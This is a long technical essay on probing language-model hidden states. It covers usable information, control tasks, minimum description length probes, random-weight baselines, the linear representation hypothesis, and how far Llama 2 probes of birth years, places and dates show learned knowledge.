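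Suppose that a later layer multiplies the two coordinates and stores the result as a third. The regression can then put a weight of 1 on the new coordinate and zero on the others, and R² rises to 1. The mutual information is still 1 bit, because an unlimited reader could already compute the product from *a* and *b*.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) describes the general case, in which a representation holds a target in a highly nonlinear form and so has high total information about it but little usable information. A probe can therefore have an R² near zero even when the hidden state determines the property exactly. By the injectivity theorem, the hidden state normally does determine any property that the prompt determines.

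### R² in bits

R² looks like a measure of fit, but it can also be read as a measure of usable information. To get there, the regression has to give a probability distribution for each person's birth year, instead of a single number. The usual choice is a Gaussian (bell curve) centered on the prediction ŷ with variance *v*. The penalty for a true year *y* is then

$$-\ln f[x](y) = \frac{(y - \hat y)^2}{2v} + \frac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi v)$$

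Xu and colleagues fix *v* at one half. This turns the first term into the squared error and the second into a constant. A reader with no hidden state does best by centering the curve on the average year, and pays the target's variance *s*² plus the constant. A reader with the hidden state pays the regression's mean squared error, MSE, plus the same constant. The usable information is the difference:

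$$I_{\mathcal V} = s^2 - \text{MSE} = R^2 s^2$$

This result depends on the unit of measurement. For Ozdemir's birth-year probe, which has an error of 80 years, the variance is 12,800 and the gain is 6,400. If the same dates were measured in centuries, the gain would be 0.64. A variance of one half also implies an overconfident reader, who expects to be within about a year of the truth but misses by 80.

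It makes more sense to let the reader fit the variance too. The best choice of *v* is the actual mean squared error, which brings the average penalty to ½ log(2πe · MSE). Without the hidden state, the best *v* is *s*² and the penalty is ½ log(2πe · *s*²). Subtracting one from the other gives

$$I_{\mathcal V} = \frac{1}{2}\log_2 \frac{s^2}{\text{MSE}} = -\frac{1}{2}\log_2(1 - R^2)$$

The unit of time now cancels out. An R² of 0.5 corresponds to half a bit, and an R² of 0.75, which halves the error, corresponds to one bit. Each further halving of the error adds another bit. Gurnee and Tegmark's R² of 0.80 for death years equals 1.16 bits, and Ozdemir's R² of 0.32 for Wikipedia readership equals 0.28 bits.

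With a standard deviation of 113 years, it takes at most about nine bits to specify a birth year exactly. If a name belongs to only one person, an unlimited reader can get all of those bits from either the name or the hidden state. The linear regression extracts half a bit. Both figures are correct, but only the half bit could depend on what the model learned in training.

The formula suits targets such as years, which can take many values. For the product *ab*, it would give an infinite gain at an R² of 1, because a bell curve can become arbitrarily narrow. For a two-valued target like *ab*, a linear classifier that assigns a probability to each value is a better reader. Adding the third coordinate raises the usable information for this classifier from 0 to 1 bit. The formula also describes the best linear predictor for the whole population, so a researcher with a sample can only estimate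 the gain.

### Subtracting what a baseline already gives

Some of the half bit may have been easy to get without the language model. A name alone can suggest a century, and a linear regression on static word vectors for the parts of the name might pick that up. A remedy is to also probe this simpler baseline and subtract its score.

*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) shows how the subtraction can mislead. Hewitt's blog post about this work, *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, gives an example in which the property is a word's part of speech. The baseline identifies each word but not its context, so a probe on it always predicts the word's most common part of speech and scores 75 percent on a sample sentence. The other representation holds the part of speech only where it is not the word's most common one, as when "record" is a verb, and is zero elsewhere.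 A probe on it scores 25 percent. Subtracting the baseline's score gives minus 50 points, although the representation supplies exactly the information the baseline lacks.

Conditional probing trains one probe on the baseline *B* alone and another on the baseline and the representation *R* together. The difference between them estimates conditional usable information:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(R \to Y \mid B) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid B, R)$$

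In the example, the combined probe scores 100 percent, so the representation adds 25 points. If the baseline is the coordinates *a* and *b*, the product *ab* adds one full bit of usable information for a linear classifier and none for a classifier with unlimited computing power.

A probe with no limits on what it can compute would not need the baseline alongside the hidden state, because a hidden state that identifies the input already contains all of the baseline's information. A linear probe may be unable to extract that information from the hidden state, so it has to be given both.

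Conditional probing changed one earlier finding. ELMo, a language model from 2018, has an input layer of static word vectors and two layers above it. Simply subtracting the input layer's score gave 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information for the first of the two upper layers and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, halving the gap. In RoBERTa, a 12-layer model, part-of-speech information had seemed to fade in the later layers. Hewitt and colleagues found that the information that faded was what the input layer already supplied, and that the rest lasted much deeper into the network. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning did not change the pattern across RoBERTa's layers.

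### Knowing as making prediction easier

Hewitt's blog post goes further and defines knowledge: "a system knows exactly what it makes easier to predict." It argues for this definition by imagining three boxes. Each receives a hard logic puzzle that asks for true-or-false values satisfying a long list of conditions.

The first box prints a solution whenever one exists. The second prints a string made up of two nonsense words, one meaning "true" and the other "false", but nobody has been told which is which. The third prints a different serial number for each puzzle. Hewitt's intuition is that the first two boxes know about the puzzles and the third does not. The second box has done nearly all the work of solving them, and a very simple decoder can finish it, whereas the third box's serial numbers make the puzzles no easier to solve.

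The three boxes have equal mutual information, since even the serial number identifies the puzzle. The injectivity theorem guarantees that a language model is at least as informative as the serial-number box. Whether the model is more like the box with the nonsense words depends on how simple a decoder can be, which usable information measures by fixing the decoder in advance.

Hewitt considers the objection that knowledge in this sense depends on the decoder, so the same network would count as knowing more if the decoder were better. One reply is to accept this. The other is that any decoder gives only a lower bound on what the network knows.

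The second reply has a problem because making something easier is a comparison with the input, and a stronger reader can also do more with the input. A linear reader gains a bit of usable information from having *ab* as a third coordinate, but a reader who can multiply gains nothing. As the reader approaches unlimited computation, the advantage of any hidden state over its prompt falls to zero. So the amount a system "knows" can be lower when measured with a stronger reader, and one reader's measurement is not a lower bound on another's. The reply that accepts relativity is more defensible. On that view, the claim "this hidden state encodes birth years" is incomplete until someone specifies the reader and the baseline.

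Hewitt concedes that a book would count as knowing things under this definition. The definition also counts information that the model never uses. Hewitt defends this by arguing that other systems may build on the same hidden states.

### Which reader to choose

Pimentel and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about probes. If the goal is mutual information, the average penalty that a probe pays can only overstate the true remaining uncertainty. With *q* for the probe's predicted probabilities,

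$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

Every probe therefore gives a lower bound on the total information, and the best-performing probe, however complex, gives the tightest one. On this view, there is no reason to prefer linear probes or to worry that a probe has learned the task instead of finding the answer in the hidden state. Researchers who use control tasks to detect such learning would be penalizing probes for something harmless.

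This follows from the first premise, that what a hidden state encodes is mutual information. But that premise also implies that a trained network encodes no more than the prompt. Hewitt and colleagues accept the mathematics but reject the premise, concluding that probing should estimate something other than mutual information. They disagree with Pimentel and colleagues less than it first appears, because Pimentel and colleagues also urge researchers to turn to "ease of extraction". Pimentel and colleagues object that nobody had defined it properly, except possibly Xu and colleagues, and that the number of layers in a probe is a poor substitute.

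The case for usable information is stronger if the question is what a model learned. Measuring usable information requires choosing a family of predictors, and Hewitt and colleagues deliberately don't say which family is correct. They treat the choice as a hypothesis about how the model arranges the information. A good linear score for birth years is then evidence that the hidden state contains something close to a timeline. A poor score is evidence against a timeline, but not against other arrangements.

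Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, reject the idea of fixing one family for all models. They argue that people value pretrained representations because they reduce the amount of labeled data needed for a new task. A probe should therefore measure how well a representation and a probe together are suited to a task from the start, which they call their inductive bias. The measure is the Bayesian evidence, the probability that the pair gives to the labels before any fitting. With *Y* for the labels, *A* for the hidden states, *w* for the probe's weights and *P* for the type of probe, it is

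$$p(Y \mid A, P) = \int p(Y \mid A, w)\, p(w \mid P)\, dw$$

A probe gives the labels a low probability if it is too simple to produce them, or so flexible that it could have produced many other sets of labels. For each representation, Immer and colleagues choose the type of probe with the highest evidence, and then compare representations.

Immer and colleagues tried this on 28 language tasks. Random representations never beat pretrained ones, although they sometimes had in earlier probing studies. For most word-level tasks, the best probe for a pretrained representation was not linear. The older static vectors, fastText, did better than BERT at predicting tense and at every word-level task in Turkish. Immer and colleagues conclude that researchers should not choose linear probes just because they are simple, and that a linear probe shows only whether a task has a linear boundary.

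That last point is fair, but a researcher may want to know specifically about a linear boundary, particularly if the next system to use the hidden states will also be linear. The objection is stronger against rankings such as Ozdemir's. All models that satisfy the injectivity theorem would tie if ranked by mutual information. If each model were tested with the probe that suited it best, the order could change again. Almudévar and Ortega make the related point that two representations may look different when read with a rigid method but identical when read with a more flexible one.

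Specifying the family may still not be enough, because usable information assumes that the reader has found the family's best member. A regression with thousands of weights needs many labeled people to come close to it. Pimentel and Cotterell therefore define a version of mutual information for a reader who starts with certain beliefs and updates them on a given number of examples. Processing can raise both this quantity and usable information. With unlimited examples, the two are equal for a reader whose family does not include the true distribution. With very few examples, Pimentel and Cotterell's reader overfitted to BERT's long vectors and predicted worse than it did with no representation.

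Researchers who intervene on a model instead of predicting from it still have to choose a reader. One method, causal abstraction, replaces part of a hidden state with the corresponding part from another input, and checks whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm says it should. To find the right part, researchers first fit a function that rearranges the hidden state. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if this function can be arbitrarily complex, then under a few assumptions, including injectivity, any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for it.

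Sutter and colleagues studied language models on the task of completing a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. With a flexible enough function, they found a perfect match between an algorithm for this task and models with random parameters. In a 410-million-parameter model, a complex function gave a nearly perfect match throughout training and even before it, when the model could not do the task. A linear function's match improved roughly in step with the model's accuracy and came close to perfect only once training was complete.

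## What the regression itself contributes

A regression learns its weights from a sample of labeled people, and it can score well for reasons that have little to do with the language model. It may fit noise, or it may learn from its own training labels which years go with which names.

### Half the variance from noise

Suppose someone replaces the birth years of *n* people with random numbers and fits an ordinary regression to them. Listed across all the people, the random numbers form a vector with *n* entries, and so does each of the *d* coordinates of the hidden state. The regression finds the weighted sum of those *d* vectors that comes closest to the random one. A random vector has no preferred direction, so on average the weighted sums can match a fraction *d*/*n* of its squared length. That fraction is the R² on the training data:

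$$\mathbb{E}\left[R^2_{\text{train}}\right] \approx \frac{d}{n}$$

A hidden state in Llama 2 13B has 5,120 coordinates. With 10,240 people, the regression therefore fits numbers randomly assigned to them with an R² of about 0.5, and with 5,120 people the R² is 1.

On held-out people, the same weights do harm, because they add random variation to every prediction. If the coordinates follow bell curves, the held-out R² is roughly

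$$R^2_{\text{held-out}} \approx -\frac{d}{n-d-1}$$

which is about −1 in this example, or twice the squared error of always guessing the average. A ridge penalty shrinks the useless weights and brings the score up towards 0, but only luck can take it above 0.

Ozdemir reports an R² of 0.00 for random numbers and doesn't mention held-out data. An ordinary regression scored on its own training data would give that result only if *d*/*n* were below 0.005, which takes more than a million people. So either the scores came from held-out people or the sample was that large. Either way, overfitting can't explain an R² above 0.5 for birth years, provided that regression used a similar number of people.

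Many probing datasets are much smaller. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, trained probes on about 14,750 songs, films and books, using hidden states with 4,096 coordinates. At that size, ordinary regression on noise would give a training R² of 0.28, so Modell penalizes large weights and reports held-out scores. Modell warns that probing the largest current models may require tens of thousands of examples, and suggests compressing the hidden states to fewer coordinates when there are too few.

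### Random tags for words

A probe can score well on held-out data by learning the task itself. Suppose it predicts a word's part of speech. If the hidden state identifies the word, the probe can memorize from its training labels that "the" is an article and "cat" is a noun, then label both correctly in new sentences. The language model may have contributed only the word's identity.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this. They took a standard corpus with 45 part-of-speech tags and gave every distinct word a random tag, drawn with the same frequencies as the real ones. If "cat" happens to get the tag for prepositions, then every "cat" in the corpus is a preposition, in the training sentences and the test sentences alike. This is a control task. No language model could have learned the random tags, so a probe that predicts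 them must have memorized them word by word. The selectivity of a probe is the gap between its two scores:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real tags} - \text{accuracy on random tags}$$

Hewitt and Liang compared a linear probe with multilayer perceptrons, small neural networks that pass their input through one or more hidden layers before predicting. These are their results for the first layer of ELMo above its word vectors:

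| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same, with dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes are almost equally accurate on real tags. But the network with 1,000 hidden units also learned nearly all of the random tags, so its 97.3 percent accuracy on real tags is much weaker evidence about ELMo. The network has over a million weights, compared with about 46,000 for the linear probe. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was then the most popular way to restrain a probe, didn't help. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units helped and barely reduced accuracy.

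The probes also made different errors. The larger probe often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, although the corpus labels it singular. The linear probe made this mistake less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the larger probe detected separate signs that the word was plural and that it was a proper noun, and combined them itself.

The linear probe can also memorize tags, since it learned 71.2 percent of the random ones. Selectivity depends on the hidden state as well as the probe, because a probe has to recognize a word to predict its random tag, and some hidden states make this easier than others. On ELMo's second layer, the linear probe was slightly less accurate (96.6 percent) but more selective (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is harder to read there, so the probe has to rely more on something closer to grammar.

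*Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered the same issue with a method that uses a prompt in place of a separate probe. The method scored 74.48 percent on random tags, so it looked worst by selectivity, although the paper's other tests had indicated the opposite. The paper concludes that not all accuracy on random labels can be credited to the probe. This seems right, because the probe supplies the list of tags but has to get the word to look up from the hidden state.

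### Random numbers for people

Barez and colleagues describe a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs. Ozdemir's random numbers fit that description, but they are a much weaker control than Hewitt and Liang's because no person appears in both the training and test data. Words do recur, so a probe can learn the random tag of "cat" from the training sentences and use it on the test sentences. Hewitt and Liang note that this limits control accuracy to the share of test words that also occur in the training data, plus chance accuracy on the rest.

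When each person appears only once, no held-out person was in the training data, so the ceiling on the random numbers is zero, even for a probe with a billion weights. A score of 0 therefore doesn't measure the probe's capacity to learn the task. It does rule out overfitting and some kinds of leakage, such as the same person appearing in both halves of the data with the same number, but it can't rule out that the probe is using clues in the name. If the regression learns that people called Friedrich tend to be born earlier than people called Kevin, it will predict birth years better than chance for Friedrichs and Kevins it has never seen, and still score 0 on the random numbers.

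A closer counterpart to the random tags would be to assign each first name a random year, shared by everyone with that name. The labels would then recur, and the score would measure how well the regression can attach arbitrary years to names. One could also shuffle the real birth years among people who share a first name. A probe that uses only the first name would do equally well before and after the shuffle.

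*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses both types of control in another setting. Its probes predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Transplants from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control gives every state at a given position the same random label, and the other shuffles the real labels among states at that position. All 50 main probes outperformed the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 AUC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so they must be using information besides position.

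Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, adds a requirement for probes that test whether a model saw certain test questions in training. Such a probe has to beat the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between those questions and the comparison set, because a probe will use anything that separates the two. For birth years, the equivalent baseline is a regression on the text of the names, without a language model.

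### Counting the cost of learning

Hewitt and Liang had to tune their probes by hand to get high selectivity. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a score that penalizes a probe for how much it has to learn. They imagine that Alice has hidden states and their tags, while Bob has only the hidden states. Alice wants to send Bob the tags in as few bits as possible. If the hidden states make the tags easy to predict, she needs very few bits.

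In the simpler of their two methods, Alice and Bob agree on a type of probe and a way of training it. Alice sends the first 0.1 percent of the tags with no help from the hidden states, at log<sub>2</sub> *K* bits per tag for *K* possible tags. Both of them train the same probe on those tags. Alice then uses its predictions to compress the next block, both retrain on everything sent so far, and they continue with larger and larger blocks until Bob has all the tags. With *t<sub>i</sub>* for the number of tags sent by stage *i*, and *p<sub>i</sub>* for the probe trained on them, the total length is

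$$L = t_1 \log_2 K \; - \; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_i\left(y_{t_i+1},\dots,y_{t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1},\dots,x_{t_{i+1}}\right)$$

A probe that predicts well after a few examples gives a shorter code than one that reaches the same accuracy only after seeing most of the data, because the second probe's early bad predictions lengthen the code.

Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Encoding the tags without a probe would take about 5,100 kilobits.

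| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kbits | 302 kbits |
| First | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kbits | 515 kbits |
| Second | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kbits | 717 kbits |

At the input layer, the probe predicted random tags more accurately than real ones, so its accuracy is not a sensible measure of what ELMo knows about grammar. Code length puts the two in the right order, with a shorter code for the real tags. Voita and Titov tested ten probes of different sizes and shapes on this layer. Accuracy gave the wrong order for eight of them, while code length gave the right order for all ten.

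Their other method includes the bits needed to encode the probe's weights in the total code length, and removes units that take more bits to encode than they save. On the first layer, it left 55 and 35 units in the two hidden layers for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones. The negative of this code length is a lower bound on the logarithm of the Bayesian evidence that Immer and colleagues later used, so the two proposals are closely related.

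For a regression on birth years, a learning curve would serve much the same purpose. Suppose two probes both reach an R² of 0.5, one trained on a thousand people and the other on a hundred thousand. The first has probably found a simple pattern in the hidden states, while the second may have learned many associations between parts of names and dates.

### Networks with random weights

Another way to find out what the regression contributes is to give it hidden states from a network that has learned nothing. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained input layer and replaced all the weights above it with random ones. The scores below are for the first layer above the input, with code lengths from the method described above:

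| Property | Trained ELMo | Random weights | Input layer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.8%, 192 kbits | 95.7%, 294 kbits | 91.3%, 462 kbits |
| Type of phrase | 86.4%, 570 kbits | 77.6%, 1,081 kbits | 75.9%, 1,149 kbits |
| Named entities | 95.0%, 27 kbits | 93.5%, 35 kbits | 92.3%, 40 kbits |
| Relation between two nouns | 75.2%, 8.8 kbits | 69.1%, 11.8 kbits | 55.8%, 15.9 kbits |

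When the upper layers had random weights, a probe still identified the part of speech 95.7 percent of the time. Random layers do better than the input layer alone because they mix in information from neighboring words, which the probe can learn to use. The probe reached 97.8 percent on the trained network, so training the upper layers added only 2.1 points, and the high accuracy is weaker evidence of grammatical knowledge than it would seem on its own. The difference in code length is larger, about a third.

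Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, attribute much of the problem to the test data. They examined 17 datasets and found that many test items also occur in the training data. In one part-of-speech dataset, by their count, a probe could get 98 percent of the test items right by looking them up. They removed the repeated items and retested probes on BERT and RoBERTa, and on copies of both with random weights. In 11 of the 17 datasets, accuracy fell more for the random copies than for the trained models. On a task of dividing sentences into short phrases, a linear probe lost 12 percent of its accuracy on BERT and 25 percent on the random copy. They conclude that description length isn't strictly necessary, because ordinary accuracy can distinguish trained from random networks once the repeated items are removed.

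Repeated parts of names are harder to remove than repeated people, because nearly every first name belongs to many people. This makes a network with random weights an especially useful baseline for birth years. Its hidden states still identify the name, so a regression's score on them should reflect whatever it can learn from names alone, provided the random layers leave the parts of the name about as easy to read as the trained layers do.

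### The case for a linear reader

Given these experiments, one reason to prefer linear probes is that they have less capacity to learn a task by themselves. A linear probe can attach a value to a name if the name has its own direction in the hidden state, but it can't multiply two coordinates together. Belinkov cites studies in which more complex probes scored higher but ranked representations in the same order as simpler ones, so a simpler probe often compares representations about as well. The ranking can change, though, if researchers use selectivity instead of accuracy to compare them.

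A second reason is that parts of a transformer read hidden states through linear maps, as Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) point out in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*. The output layer computes each token's logit as a weighted sum of the final hidden state. Attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions, also applies a linear map to what it moves. If later parts of the network read hidden states this way, a linear probe reads roughly what they can read.

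Saurez and colleagues state this as a theorem. If the network can use a linear map to recover some feature of the text, such as which country it is about, then there is a vector *w* for which the weighted sum *w* · *h* gives the relevant output for any hidden state *h*. Two texts that need the same output must have the same weighted sum, so their hidden states can differ only in directions at right angles to *w*. The information about the feature therefore lies along the same direction, *w*, whatever else the text is about.

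The theorem assumes that a linear map can recover the feature, which is what a linear probe tests, so it doesn't show that any particular feature is linear. It also has little bearing on birth years. When Llama 2 is about to write a year, its output layer must give the correct next digit a high logit, but nothing in the architecture requires the hidden state at the end of a person's name to contain the year as a quantity that rises steadily from Cleopatra to Einstein.

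Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, but replaced the usual linear output layer with a small nonlinear network. The model got about 95 percent of the answers right, while a linear probe on the same hidden states got about 20 percent. In some training runs, the model happened to arrange the numbers in a circular pattern, and in those runs the linear probe worked too. When a nonlinear component reads the hidden states, the model can use arrangements that a linear probe can't decode. Transformers also have such components inside them, and Saurez and colleagues exempt some of these from their theory, including the part of attention that computes how much weight each position gets.

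The third reason is that researchers have found many features that lie along directions. Saurez and colleagues took the direction for "France" from that word's hidden state and used it to classify phrases such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". With five countries, this was right 83 percent of the time in Llama 3 8B. The method trains no probe, so this accuracy can't come from a probe learning the task. However, the figure is for the best of the model's 1,024 attention heads, and picking the best one takes labeled examples, so the figure is somewhat inflated.

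### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent features as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 447 new papers that used the term in 2025, compared with two in 2022. It distinguishes a strong version, in which every feature that a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version is false, because language models represent the days of the week on a circle, for example, and some represent numbers on a spiral. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because it allows for features that aren't directions.

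Evidence for the weak version includes linear probes for sentiment, grammatical number, political leaning, and the latitude and longitude of places. But a finding for one feature doesn't carry over to others, and the theoretical results don't carry over from layer to layer. Lee and colleagues note that the best-known proofs concern only the final layer, whereas experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network. Nobody has a good explanation for this. The proofs therefore don't directly justify a linear probe at a middle layer, where Ozdemir's regression got the scores quoted earlier.

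Lee and colleagues want each claim to name a model, a place in the network, a feature, a set of inputs and a tolerance. With *h*(*x*) for the hidden state, *y*(*x*) for the feature, ℓ for a measure of error and 𝒟 for the distribution of inputs, a feature is linearly represented if

$$\exists\, W, b: \quad \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\ell\big(W h(x) + b,\; y(x)\big)\right] \le \varepsilon$$

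Stated this way, Ozdemir's result is that the middle layer of Llama 2 13B, at the last token of "basic information about" a person, linearly represents birth years for people in the sample, to within an error of 80 years. That claim is specific enough to test, and readers would not mistake it for a general claim about what the model knows.

### Products and curves

The choice of feature can matter as much as the choice of probe. Lee and colleagues describe a small GPT model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to classify the stone on a square as black or white were only 62 to 75 percent accurate, but accuracy rose to 99 percent when linear probes were trained to classify the stone as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent.

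The two labels are easy to convert into each other. Let *a* be +1 for a stone that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's stone, and let *b* be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The stone is black exactly when *ab* is +1. A linear probe can't multiply *a* by *b*, so it can predict *a* almost perfectly and still do badly on color. Someone who tried only the color label would have concluded that the model represented the board poorly.

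Curved arrangements cause a different problem. Suppose a model's hidden states place the seven days of the week at equal distances around a circle, and a researcher numbers the days from 1 to 7 and fits a linear regression to predict the number. Days 7 and 1 are neighbors on the circle but lie at opposite ends of the scale. The best linear fit has an R² of 0.66, although the position on the circle determines the day exactly. A linear classifier with a separate weighted sum for each day would get all seven right. Both probes are linear and use the same hidden states, so the difference in results comes entirely from treating the day as a number.

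Modell's method, the Manifold Probe, avoids fixing the label in advance. An ordinary regression takes the year *z* as given and looks for weights. The Manifold Probe looks for weights and for a smooth function *f* of the year at the same time, choosing the pair that minimizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(f(z_i) - w^{T}x_i - b\right)^2 + \lambda_w \lVert w \rVert_2^2 + \lambda_f J(f)$$

where *x<sub>i</sub>* is a hidden state and *J*(*f*) penalizes functions that bend too sharply. The function must have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the training data, because otherwise the best choice would be *f* = 0. Having found one function, the method looks for another that is uncorrelated with it, and so on. Together the functions trace the shape on which the hidden states lie.

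Modell applied this to the release dates of songs, films and books in Llama 2 7B. The function a linear probe could predict best was very close to the year itself. But the probe could predict other functions too, and after a rotation these roughly separated the decades from one another, from the 1950s to the 2010s. The dates lie on a curve that bends through several dimensions, so a regression on the year captures only part of the arrangement. For places in the United States, the best function was easier to predict than either latitude or longitude, and some of the other functions picked out individual states.

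### What high and low scores support

A high held-out score from a linear probe shows that some weighted sum of the hidden state tracks the property, for inputs like those in the sample. To credit this to the model's training, the probe should score clearly higher on the trained network than on one with random weights, and higher than a regression on the raw text. If labels can recur, as with words or first names, it should also score much lower on a control task that exploits the recurrence. Ozdemir's result passes the test for overfitting, but the post's random numbers can't show whether the regression used what Llama 2 had learned about each person or what names reveal about their period.

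A low score does not establish that the information is absent, although researchers have often read it that way. Belinkov quotes one early paper in which low accuracy "suggests this information is not represented in the hidden state". The Othello probes and the model with a nonlinear output layer are counterexamples. Lee and colleagues also report that a linear map can take a country's hidden state to that of its capital, but that similar maps work poorly for companies and their chief executives, although the models had learned both relations well. Linear maps tend to work when the two names often occur together in the training data. Braun treats a negative result as weak evidence of absence because it concerns only linear decoding at the chosen layer and position.

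It is sensible to try a nonlinear probe too, but it won't always settle whether the hidden state contains the property. *Refit the Probe* (2026) studies small networks trained on artificial tasks. Adding a hidden layer to the probe raised accuracy from 0.804 to 0.852 in one case and lowered it from 0.560 to 0.525 in another. A larger probe can extract more, but it also needs more training data. Pimentel and others have recommended reporting accuracy for probes ranging from simple to complex. If accuracy rises sharply with the first few hidden units, the hidden state probably contains the property in a form that a weighted sum can't read. If accuracy rises slowly, and only as the probe becomes very large, the probe is probably learning the task itself. If every probe fails, a researcher can still try another way of coding the label, more training examples, or a different layer or prompt before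 concluding that the model lacks the information.

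## Predicting facts about people and places the probe has not seen

The strongest argument that a probe measures a language model's knowledge relies on people whom the researcher left out of the regression's training data. Suppose Marie Curie is one of them, and that the regression, given the hidden state for her name, predicts that she died in about 1934. The argument then goes:

1. The regression never saw Curie's dates.
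2. It predicts them anyway, as it does for thousands of other held-out people.
3. Her name alone does not give them away.
4. Apart from the name, the hidden state depends only on the language model's parameters.
5. So the parameters must have supplied the dates.

The fourth premise follows from how language models work, but the other three are less certain than they seem. The conclusion may also be too strong, because a regression with a typical error of 90 years can place Curie in roughly the right era but is too imprecise to date her death.

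### Maps and timelines from Llama 2

The best-known evidence for the second premise comes from Gurnee and Tegmark. Their ridge probes on Llama 2 covered six sets of names. These are the R² scores on held-out names, with a nonlinear probe for comparison:

| Names, and what the probe predicts | Number | 7B, linear | 70B, linear | 70B, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world: latitude and longitude | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
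| Places in the United States: the same | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Places in New York City: the same | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Historical figures: year of death | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books: release date | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| *New York Times* headlines: publication date | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

For world places, an R² of 0.91 means that the probe's root-mean-square error is 70 percent lower than it would be if the probe always guessed the average location. For historical figures, an R² of 0.84 means a 60 percent reduction relative to guessing the average. A nonlinear probe, a small network with 256 hidden units, hardly improved on the linear one. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as strong evidence that the model represents space and time linearly.

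They also varied the prompt. Asking for the fact, for example with "What is the latitude and longitude of" before the name, made little or no difference. Putting ten random tokens before the name or writing the name in capitals lowered the score. But Ozdemir's longer prompt raised the score of Llama 2 13B, so the effect of a prompt in one experiment does not reliably predict its effect in another.

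Scores rose with the size of the model. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, found the same pattern when they probed many smaller models with the same world places. Even tiny models gave a recognizable map. Larger models also have longer hidden states, which give a regression more coordinates to use. To check whether this explained the higher scores, Godey and colleagues doubled the length of the hidden states by repeating each one, and scores fell slightly. This was a weak test, because copied coordinates give a linear regression no new weighted sums to choose from, so there was no reason to expect higher scores.

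Their other results do suggest that the score depends on the text a model was trained on. In the Pythia models, whose training data is public, errors tended to be somewhat smaller for places in countries whose names appeared more often in a sample of that data. The population of a place made no difference to the size of the errors.

The first version of Gurnee and Tegmark's paper concluded that language models learn "not merely superficial statistics, but literal world models". In *muddles about models*, Marcus objected that a correlation with space or time is not a model of either, though he did not dispute the results. The later version of the paper makes the more cautious claim that the models have "basic ingredients of a world model".

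### A map made of country centers

The first premise is true, but it leaves out the people the regression was trained on. Gurnee and Tegmark kept up to 350 of the most famous people who died in each decade and held out about a fifth of the names. For someone who died in the 1930s, the regression could have been trained on about 280 others who died in the same decade.

Gurnee and Tegmark themselves describe how this could mislead. Suppose a language model has learned which country each place is in and nothing else about location. Its hidden state has one coordinate per country, equal to 1 if the place is in that country and 0 if not. The regression can then give each coordinate a weight equal to the average latitude of the country's places in the training data:

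$$\text{latitude} = 46\,h_{\text{France}} + 36\,h_{\text{Japan}} - 10\,h_{\text{Brazil}} + \dots$$

Lyon was not in the regression's training data, but its hidden state has a 1 for France, so the regression predicts 46 degrees north, close to the true 45.8. Lille gets the same prediction, though it is nearly five degrees north of Lyon. With a second regression for longitude, every held-out place lands at the center of its country, and the plotted predictions look like a rough map of the world. But the language model does not encode that France is north of Brazil. The regression learned that, and the rest of the map's layout, from its training labels.

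Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, measured how well such a probe would score on the same datasets. A predictor given only each place's true country, which predicted the average coordinates of that country's training places, had an R² of 0.96, compared with 0.91 for Llama 2 70B. A predictor given only the century in which each person died had an R² of 1.00 after rounding.

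These scores are so high because the samples are so spread out. Differences between countries account for 96 percent of the variance in latitude and 97 percent in longitude. The historical figures died over a span of nearly 2,800 years, so differences between centuries account for 99.6 percent of the variance in their dates of death. A probe could therefore get a high R² on such data even if the model encoded only which country or century a name belongs to, with some mistakes, and had no map or timeline.

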